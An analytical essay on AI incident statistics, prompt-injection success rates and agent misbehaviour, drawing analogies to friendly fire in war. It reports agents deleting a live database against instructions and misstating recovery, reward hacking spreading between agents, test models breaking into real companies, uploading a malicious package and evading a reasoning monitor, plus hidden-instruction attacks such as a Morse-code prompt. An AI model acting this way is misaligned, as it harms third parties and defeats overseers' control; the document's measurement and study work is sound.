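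A high share of false alarms can't show that a classifier does more harm than good unless we also know how much harm each false alarm causes and how much each correct refusal prevents. Forty-nine wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped may be acceptable if each wastes a minute of the user's time and the harmful request could have helped someone build a weapon. The same ratio is much harder to defend if a false alarm closes someone's account and the harmful request would have failed anyway. A company could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking a random sample of the users it blocked what they were trying to do and how the block affected them.

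## What do AI incident records show about attacks, misuse and system errors?

System errors make up a shrinking share of incidents in the AI Incident Database, mainly because reports of fraud, most of it misuse, have grown so quickly. If AI harms followed the pattern of the Gulf War, that share would be growing. The database contains very few attacks on deployed AI systems, so it can't show whether such attacks are becoming rarer.

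### How many incidents there are

The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024. The next edition counted 362 for 2025, according to Globaia, a website with its own list of AI incidents. That is an increase of 55 per cent. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports growth of 50 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, which implies about 100 incidents in 2022.

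The AI Incident Database's editors publish a roundup of new entries every three months. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers August to October 2025, and four more followed, the latest on 6 November 2026. By mid-November 2026, the database's front page showed an incident numbered 1828, 210 higher than the last number in the July roundup.

| When editors added the entries | New entries | Per month |
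|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | at least 210 | about 60 |

These figures depend on how fast the editors work as well as on how often AI causes harm. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July, only 56 are dated to those three months. Another 35 date from earlier in 2026 and 53 from previous years, and four have no date.

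Of the 53 older incidents, 41 are from 2025. Adding them to the AI Index's 362 would raise that year's total by 11 per cent. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing in this way. Two years can therefore be compared fairly only if their incidents were counted equally long after each year ended, as was roughly the case for the AI Index's 233 and 362.

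### The falling share of system errors

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's entries into seven risk domains. In one version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all entries and system failures for 22 per cent. Among entries for 2025 alone, malicious actors' share was 57 per cent.

That version had 426 malicious entries, so it must have held about 1,200 entries in total. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total for 13 October 2025. The 57 per cent therefore probably covers only the first nine or ten months of the year. The MIT AI Risk Repository's current summary ranks the two domains in the same order but gives no percentages.

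The tracker's yearly trends show the same pattern. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to "lack of capability or robustness" fell. The latter category is the best available measure of errors because it contains the vast majority of the entries for system failures.

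Booth reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in AI incident records before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined.

Growth in misuse lowers errors' share of incidents without preventing any errors, as with the online shop's 50 scam letters. The falling share is therefore not evidence that AI systems have become more reliable.

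### Did errors fall in number?

The tracker's summaries don't give the percentage of incidents that were errors in each year. Total incidents rose by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, so the number of errors fell only if their share of incidents dropped by more than 36 per cent. If their share dropped from 20 per cent to 15, for example, there would still be more errors in 2025 than in 2024.

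Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. The counts below give a rough comparison with that year, assuming the malicious share of 57 per cent held for all of 2025.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | about 26 | about 206 |
| All other incidents | about 78 | about 156 |
| Total | about 104 | 362 |
| Malicious share | 25% | 57% |

On these figures, other incidents in the database doubled in number, but their share fell from 75 to 43 per cent because fraud and other malicious uses grew faster.

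The table doesn't show whether errors rose or fell, because "all other incidents" also includes discrimination, misinformation and harm from people's relationships with chatbots. Booth reports that the first two fell in 2025 and the third rose. Failures of capability could have fallen too, but a large fall since 2022 is unlikely because the whole group doubled. The estimate also combines figures that different people calculated at different times, so only its general direction is reliable.

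### Fraud is misuse

The tracker attributed 426 entries to malicious actors, and 329 of these (77 per cent) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Those 329 entries make up about 27 per cent of the whole record. In a typical case, scammers misuse a working tool, as they do in voice-cloning fraud, to make a video in which a well-known doctor appears to recommend a fake cure.

The other malicious entries are little help in measuring attacks on AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository classes very few incidents from the past three years as cyberattacks, and that category is for attacks that people carry out with AI. Attacks on AI systems have a separate category in the taxonomy's privacy and security domain. Almost none of the incidents in the malicious share are therefore attacks on AI systems.

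The titles in Atherton's May–July roundup give an idea of how rare attacks on deployed systems are in the database. He places 11 of the 148 entries in a group for AI agents and cybersecurity. Three of them fit the definition of an attack:

- Someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate the court's AI system.
- Attackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts.
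- A user sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

Of the other eight, three are misuse, such as phishing sites made with Google's Gemini, and five are errors by AI systems or the people running them. In another incident in the batch, vandals smashed a stopped Waymo robotaxi with a passenger inside, which might count as a fourth attack.

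Three attacks in three months are compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 attacks per three-month period. The count could double or fall to zero from one roundup to the next by chance alone. It also omits most of the attacks that defences blocked.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, another record, lists 5 cyberattacks made with AI for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The evidence for 146 of the 289 cases has the list's highest grade, but 201 cases have only one independent publisher, and according to the site, its counts "show what got noticed". The increase is so steep that greater attention probably doesn't fully explain it. But the increase is in misuse of AI, so AI systems themselves could have become safer from attack during the same period.

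### Errors by defences

The incidents most like friendly fire are also hard to count because the editors have no category for them. The May–July batch includes a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. In another entry, an AI-assisted threat report from the security company Koi Security allegedly led to the blocking of a legitimate video service's domains. In two more, police allegedly arrested the wrong person because of facial recognition.

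Atherton groups the Koi case with AI agents and cybersecurity, and the other three with public-sector power and automated institutional decisions. Both groupings are sensible, but a researcher checking whether defensive systems' errors were increasing would have to read every entry and decide whether to count 8,000 wrongful bans as one failure or 8,000.

### Changes in what editors look for

The roundups for February–April and May–July 2026 show how much the counts depend on the editors' research. The table simplifies the roundups' groups and merges two from Atherton's February–April edition, agents' workflow failures and cyber misuse, because the next edition combined them.

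| Editors' group | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and harm to individuals | 9 | 11 |
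| Public authorities and institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Other | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Recorded political incidents rose from 16 in the first batch to 25 in the second, but 14 of those 25 come from Kosovo, where reports of manipulated election videos had prompted Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards in time. Without the Kosovo incidents, the number would have fallen to 11.

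Where people search for incidents can also affect the recorded balance between misuse and errors. Early in 2026, Atherton looked for missed incidents in the news and fact-checking services of south-eastern Europe. Nine of the 22 scams in the February–April batch came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several of these dated from 2024 or earlier. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake advertisements and have little reason to report that an AI agent deleted a company's files. A search of their archives will therefore find more fraud than errors, whatever the true proportions.

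Together, errors in formal records, failures of physical systems and agents' mistakes rose from about 22 per cent of entries in the first batch to about 28 per cent in the second. This rise is the opposite of the tracker's long-term trend, but it is no better evidence that AI systems have changed. Atherton says the second batch includes a cluster of self-driving vehicle incidents that partly reflects what the editors were researching, and many of the legal errors date from 2025.

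### What the news leaves out

The editors can find only what someone has published. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and that nearly all submitted reports are in English. The recent searches in the Balkans were an attempt to correct the language bias.

*From Incidents to Insights* found that the number of news reports attached to an incident often depends on a single prolific submitter. The number therefore may not show how much attention the incident received. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for reports when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

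Selective news coverage can distort system errors' share of recorded incidents, even if the selection never changes. Suppose fraud and system errors are equally common, but journalists are three times as likely to report a fraud as an error. Errors will then make up 25 per cent of recorded incidents instead of 50. If frauds later lose their novelty and journalists cover both kinds equally, the recorded share of errors will double even if the number of errors stays the same.

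Friendly-fire researchers also had to deal with unreported incidents, but they had a list of casualties to compare against. No equivalent list exists of people harmed by AI. Companies' internal records may be far larger than the public ones. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that AI companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents involving agents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so the database would exclude many of them. If 1 per cent of 20,000 such incidents qualified, they would still add 200 entries, more than the editors added from May to July.

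### One entry can contain thousands of harms

The database counts each incident once, regardless of how much harm it caused. In November 2026 its front page listed a Taiwanese romance scam that had allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software, and a self-driving bus in Japan that scraped a stone wall without injuring anyone. If incidents were weighted by harm, the scam would outweigh thousands like the bus accident.

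A single incident entry can describe many harmful conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. A language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these entries described 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

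Nine of the 12 entries for 2025 were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all the estimated harms must come from the other three, which combined many cases. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users affected. The estimate rose so sharply because a company published a figure in 2025, while the database recorded only two individual deaths for 2024. The increase doesn't mean that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

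### Can a language model sort the incidents?

The tracker's shares also depend on whether its language model puts incidents in the right categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports and independently classified each incident by risk domain, subdomain, cause, severity of harm and level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each classification.

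The researchers ran eight models on the same incidents. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. Several models agreed with the consensus on domain, cause and severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but four did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model when run three times on the same incidents, with an average score of 94 per cent.

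Agreement between the reviewers was not always high, and for severity it was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison also favours the models, because it scores them against the consensus but scores the reviewers against each other. If each reviewer is wrong about a different two of the ten incidents, they agree with each other on six, but each matches the correct consensus on eight. A model that gets seven right would then beat the "human" score of six while being less accurate than either reviewer.

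Ten incidents are too few to measure accuracy well. If a model had put all ten in the right domain, its true accuracy could still be as low as 69 per cent. The researchers also tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, which tends to inflate the result. They acknowledge both limits and plan a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

This uncertainty matters less for the main trend than for rare categories. Most frauds are easy to recognise, and random mistakes of roughly the same size each year would not produce a steady rise in the malicious share. But such mistakes could make the count for a rare category useless. If the model wrongly labelled 1 per cent of 1,200 entries as attacks on AI systems, it would add 12 false attacks, perhaps as many as there were real ones. Patriot's operators had the same base-rate problem with friendly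 aircraft.

Changing the model's instructions for classifying incidents may also change the share in a category. The earlier version of the tracker classed 35 per cent of incidents as high risk under the AI Act, and the current one classes 26 per cent. New incidents alone could explain the drop only if the database had added more than 400 entries, none of them high risk. A change in how the model classifies incidents is more likely to explain it.

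The model also assigns each incident to only one domain, so when scammers trick a badly designed support bot, it records either the attack or the design error. The researchers suggest that a future version could score how relevant each domain is, which would keep both causes.

### Incidents per use

Mengesha and colleagues note that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Recorded incidents increased only about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, so incidents per chatbot user almost certainly fell.

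It would be a mistake to conclude that AI became safer by the same factor. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × proportion of harms recorded.

If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 while recorded incidents rose by 55 per cent, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22 per cent. Nobody knows what proportion of harm was recorded in either year, so the fall could mean that AI caused 22 per cent less harm per use, or that harm per use stayed the same and the proportion recorded fell from, say, 10 per cent to 7.8 per cent.

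The proportion of incidents that get reported could have risen or fallen. Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would raise the proportion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that incidents also become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Its index combines the database with sources such as company disclosures and notices to online platforms, and shows incidents declining relative to use. But the paper says growing underreporting is probably by far the stronger bias in the database. If so, some of the decline in the part of the index drawn from the database reflects missing reports.

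The total also has no natural unit of exposure, because it combines incidents as different as crashes, false legal citations and stolen pensions. For robotaxis, exposure might be measured in miles; for agents, in tasks; and for scams, in the number of people who see a fake advertisement. No single denominator would therefore give a meaningful overall rate. Dividing frauds by chatbot users, for example, would be misleading because many victims of deepfake fraud have never used a chatbot.

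News coverage is a poor measure of exposure. According to the OECD's monitor, which listed about 19,273 incidents and hazards by late November 2026, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends on what journalists write about, so a boom in AI business news would lower it just as an improvement in safety would.

### Methods from disease surveillance

To interpret AI incident reports, Abraham and colleagues adapt methods from public health agencies, which have long had to act on incomplete reports of disease. When more people test positive, these agencies must work out whether an infection is spreading, the population has grown or doctors are testing more. For AI, their procedure estimates when incidents happened to correct for late reporting, then divides the number of incidents by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention. The result helps experts place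 a type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated".

They were motivated partly by the attention that informal claims can attract. In a 2026 blog post, Atherton wrote that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

Abraham and colleagues could properly test the AI Incident Database on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision and the number of miles they drive. The database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, and had none in 57 per cent of the months. The researchers used statistical models to infer phases from the database and compared them with phases from California's records. The agreement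 was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is a discouraging result for a type of incident that journalists cover closely. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since the statistical states don't correspond exactly to the six phases and 75 incidents over more than ten years is little data for a model. Experts who read the same data found changes that the statistics had missed. But experts on self-driving cars already know when the industry had its crises, so it isn't clear they would do as well with a new kind of harm.

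Deepfakes had no official measure of exposure, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of old stars every two years. They measured media attention by how often people searched Google for "deepfake". Stars don't measure how many videos people make. A wave of real frauds would also increase searches, so adjusting for attention could remove some of the growth in harm that the researchers wanted to detect.

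Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs less data. An analyst picks one narrowly defined harm and estimates whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. If both are rising, the harm is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is "mitigating". When the evidence is too weak, the analyst is supposed to call the harm "unclassifiable". Comparing two years works even if the record omits most incidents, provided it omits the same proportion in both. That condition can easily fail, as the Kosovo search shows.

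Mandatory reporting would make this condition easier to meet, but the new AI laws will add little to public records. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only the most serious events at a few leading developers, and neither requires public disclosure.

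## Do speed, autonomy and weaker attacks affect AI agents in the same way?

Speed and long periods of unsupervised work make AI agents harder for people to check, but there is little evidence that either makes the agents err more often. Attacks succeed less often against the newest agents than against earlier ones, yet some of the newest agents still cheat or do damage when nobody is attacking them. Most of this evidence comes from tests. Unlike the editors of incident records, testers know how many runs they carried out, so they can calculate rates.

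Each of the three conditions that might have increased friendly fire has a counterpart for AI agents.

| In war | For an AI agent | Evidence that would confirm the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fast tempo | Many actions per minute and little time for review | The same agent does more harm per action on the same tasks when reviewers have less time |
| Long range | Work that goes beyond what a person can check | Errors per step rise as tasks get longer |
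| Weak enemy | Fewer attacks, or fewer that succeed | Errors per task rise when attacks fall and the agent stays the same |

### Speed and time for review

In war, a fast tempo leaves the person who might fire by mistake with less time to look and less sleep. An AI agent doesn't need sleep, so its speed mainly affects the people who check its work.

Suppose an agent takes 30 actions a minute, and one action in 1,000 is a harmful mistake. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds per action can check three a minute, so about nine in ten mistakes go unchecked. If the agent has to wait for approval, it still makes one mistake per 1,000 actions, but the reviewer has a chance to stop every one. A test of speed's effect would have to measure errors and harm separately, and per action, rather than per day as in the British friendly-fire rates.

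An AI agent can delete data before anyone has time to object. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in public posts that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. No attacker was involved, so this was a self-inflicted failure.

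Slowing the agent down would have helped only if someone had been watching. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent may issue just as many mistaken commands, but they affect test data. Separation reduces the harm per error, whereas deadlier weapons increased it in war.

Nobody knows how often agents delete things they shouldn't. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, of which 622 describe destructive actions. Its classifier rated 121 of all the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and come from an unknown number of tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

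Reviewers are even less likely to keep up when many agents work together. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI test agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Errors can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per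 cent of those without one.

In a group of agents, a reviewer who catches a cheat after other agents have seen it may be too late to stop it from spreading. The experiments also show that agents that share their work do not make errors independently. Two hundred cheating runs could come from one cheat that spread, just as one Kuwaiti pilot may have caused three aircraft losses.

### Work beyond what a person can check

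Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one error is 2 per cent in a 20-step task and 86 per cent in a 2,000-step task. The range hypothesis is the stronger claim that the chance of error at each step rises as the agent gets further from anyone who can correct it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) could help to settle this. It gives agents tasks that they can do properly or by a shortcut, such as skipping a verification step. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, with longer chains representing longer work. Chain length is an imperfect substitute for range because it changes how much work the agent does without necessarily changing how well a person could check it.

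Checking also gets harder when an agent misreports what it did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The limit on these agents' "range" therefore depended on whether anyone read the logs. But METR could collect only incidents that somebody had noticed, so any that escaped monitoring would be missing.

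More capable agents may also do more damage per error. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model the institute tested had tried to cheat. The institute warned that as models become more capable, the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat at the same rate. Its figures are minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

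### Attacks that succeed less often

Prompt injection means hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. AI companies publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude models, as reported by The Decoder and the news site VentureBeat.

| Claude model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
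| Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browser, no safeguards | 50.7% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | – |
| Mythos Preview | Browser, no safeguards | 5.9% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
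| Opus 5 | Later Gray Swan test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

Only rows with the same test can be compared, and those rows show a clear improvement. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8 show that safeguards outside the model can make more difference than a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.8 per cent.

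An AI agent's vulnerability to attack depends on its setting as well as its model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, repeated attacks succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

Attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rate for 100 attempts would be 99 per cent. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and a real attacker can look for the easy ones.

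OpenAI reports how often its models resist attacks. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but 97.13 per cent of those hidden in outside material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About 29 in 1,000 of the hidden attacks therefore succeeded.

In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou warned that testing a model against a fixed set of attacks creates a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Public competitions account for this. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or in over 3 per cent of attempts. A later competition also required that the user not notice the attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people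 made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted them all.

These figures measure how well agents resist attacks, so they can't show whether attackers are becoming fewer or less skilled. The closest counterpart in the Gulf War is the armour on American tanks, which stopped Iraqi rounds far better than American ones. Similarly, a defence against hidden instructions may do nothing to stop an agent from deciding on its own to delete a file.

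### Cheating with no attacker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

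| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's "share of runs" is a rate per run, so it doesn't change when attacks become rarer. The almost 80-fold gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

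Smaller differences are less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which narrowly excludes the estimates for GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1 per cent) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 per cent). The average also doesn't show which scenarios the errors occur in. A model could score 0.8 per cent by cheating in one run in five of a single scenario and never in the other 24, and a company whose work resembled that scenario would face a 20 per cent rate.

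The scenarios also don't reflect how often such situations arise in ordinary use, and the score counts a deleted file and a harmless trick on the scorer equally. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself, but the companies it ranks include its own customers, since it lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform.

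### Both kinds of failure in the same models

A model can resist attackers well and still do harm on its own. The two measures below come from different tests, so the numbers in a row can't be added together or used to calculate a share.

| Claude model | Attacks | Failures with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding test | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one METR task set |
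| Mythos 5 | Lowest success rate until then on Gray Swan's test | Severe harmful action in about 80% of runs of an Anthropic simulation |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test | Cheated in 14.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test |

The METR figure appears in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and covers an early version of an unusually revealing set of tasks. Mythos 5 is the clearest case. In its system card, Anthropic reported the best prompt-injection result to date, but also that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" while pursuing a user's goals.

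Developers' rankings also depend on the measure. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, while the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs.

Self-inflicted failures have also become rarer in some newer models. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, compared with 14.1 per cent for Opus 5, a 3.4-fold fall. Anthropic also found less self-initiated risky behaviour in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Successful attacks on Gray Swan's test fell 2.75-fold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Opus figures compare different pairs of models, but they give no reason to think that resistance to attack is improving much faster than agents' own behaviour.

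In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had broken rules to complete a user's task in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If the true rate were 0.005 per cent, a service with 100 million completions a day would still have 5,000 such cases daily.

None of this shows that weaker attacks cause more errors, though they could do so indirectly if companies that feel safe from attackers give their agents more permissions or stop checking their work. Comparing model generations can't test this, because training changes resistance to attack and other behaviour at the same time. A company could test it by recording errors per task before and after adding a safeguard against prompt injection, keeping the model, permissions and kind of work the same. If errors rose only after it later loosened the permissions, the loosening would be a likelier cause than the weaker threat.

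### Four intrusions during tests

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

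The models made different kinds of error:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack.
- An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued.
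- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Opus 4.7's error is the closest to friendly fire, because the model mistook a real company for a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better target identification could have helped, as it could have for many tank crews in the Gulf.

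Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. A gunner usually stops firing when he learns that his target is a friend, so a remedy for friendly fire may not work on an agent like this.

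In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severe harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

The incident rate depends greatly on which runs are counted. Anthropic at first found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. TechSpot reports that these incidents covered six runs, or one in 23,500. A fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, and Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, which makes the rate one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. The 80 per cent figure applies to runs that did, in which the test was misconfigured and had no permitted solution. None of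 the three figures measures how common such situations are in ordinary use, which is needed to estimate how often incidents would happen there.

### Whose failure was it?

The companies that Claude broke into would reasonably record the break-ins as attacks. For Anthropic, they were self-inflicted failures, because no outsider had tried to make its models fail. Its testing partner had left internet access on, and the models had acted recklessly. The break-ins were not misuse either, since nobody had used Claude with the aim of harming those companies.

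Anthropic described the intrusions as a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treated them as a failure of containment more than a story about attackers. An analyst who merged the victims' records with Anthropic's could count each intrusion twice, once as an attack and once as an error.

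The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic thinks isolating the tests properly would have prevented the four intrusions, but it wouldn't have changed the model's behaviour.

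The harm fell on outsiders, so a developer that counted only damage to its own systems would have recorded almost none. A safety record for AI agents has to include harm to third parties, even though the developer may learn of that harm only if the victims notice it and can work out whose agent was responsible.

### Attackers adapt and use the agent's own errors

Prompt injection is an attack, but it works much like friendly fire because the agent mistakes an attacker's hidden instructions for ones it should follow. The same weakness can lead to both accidental harm and harm caused by an attacker. For example, an agent with permission to delete a live database could delete it by mistake or because an attacker made it do so.

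Suppose such a permission leads to ten accidental deletions a year and ten by hijacked agents. If a second approval step stops half of each, total deletions fall from twenty to ten, but the agent's own errors still cause half of them. Engineers who classified the permission only as a security problem, or only as a reliability problem, would count only half of the approval step's benefit.

A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can be misled by the same errors as the agent, so it gives less protection than an independent check. Anthropic replayed the three intrusions it had studied in depth through its monitors. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it too.

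Unlike ordinary errors, attacks also change in response to defences. Suppose attackers plant hidden instructions 1,000 times a year for a browser agent that makes 50 serious errors of its own. Without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed. At that rate, attackers would hijack the agent 315 times, and its own errors would make up 14 per cent of the harm. With safeguards, the rate is 0.5 per cent, so they would succeed five times and the agent's own errors would make up 91 per cent of the harm. If they then tried ten times as often, they would succeed 50 times, and the agent's own errors would make up only half the harm. They might also find a method that works more often. Zou reports that between 15 and 50 per cent of successful attacks carry over from one model to another.

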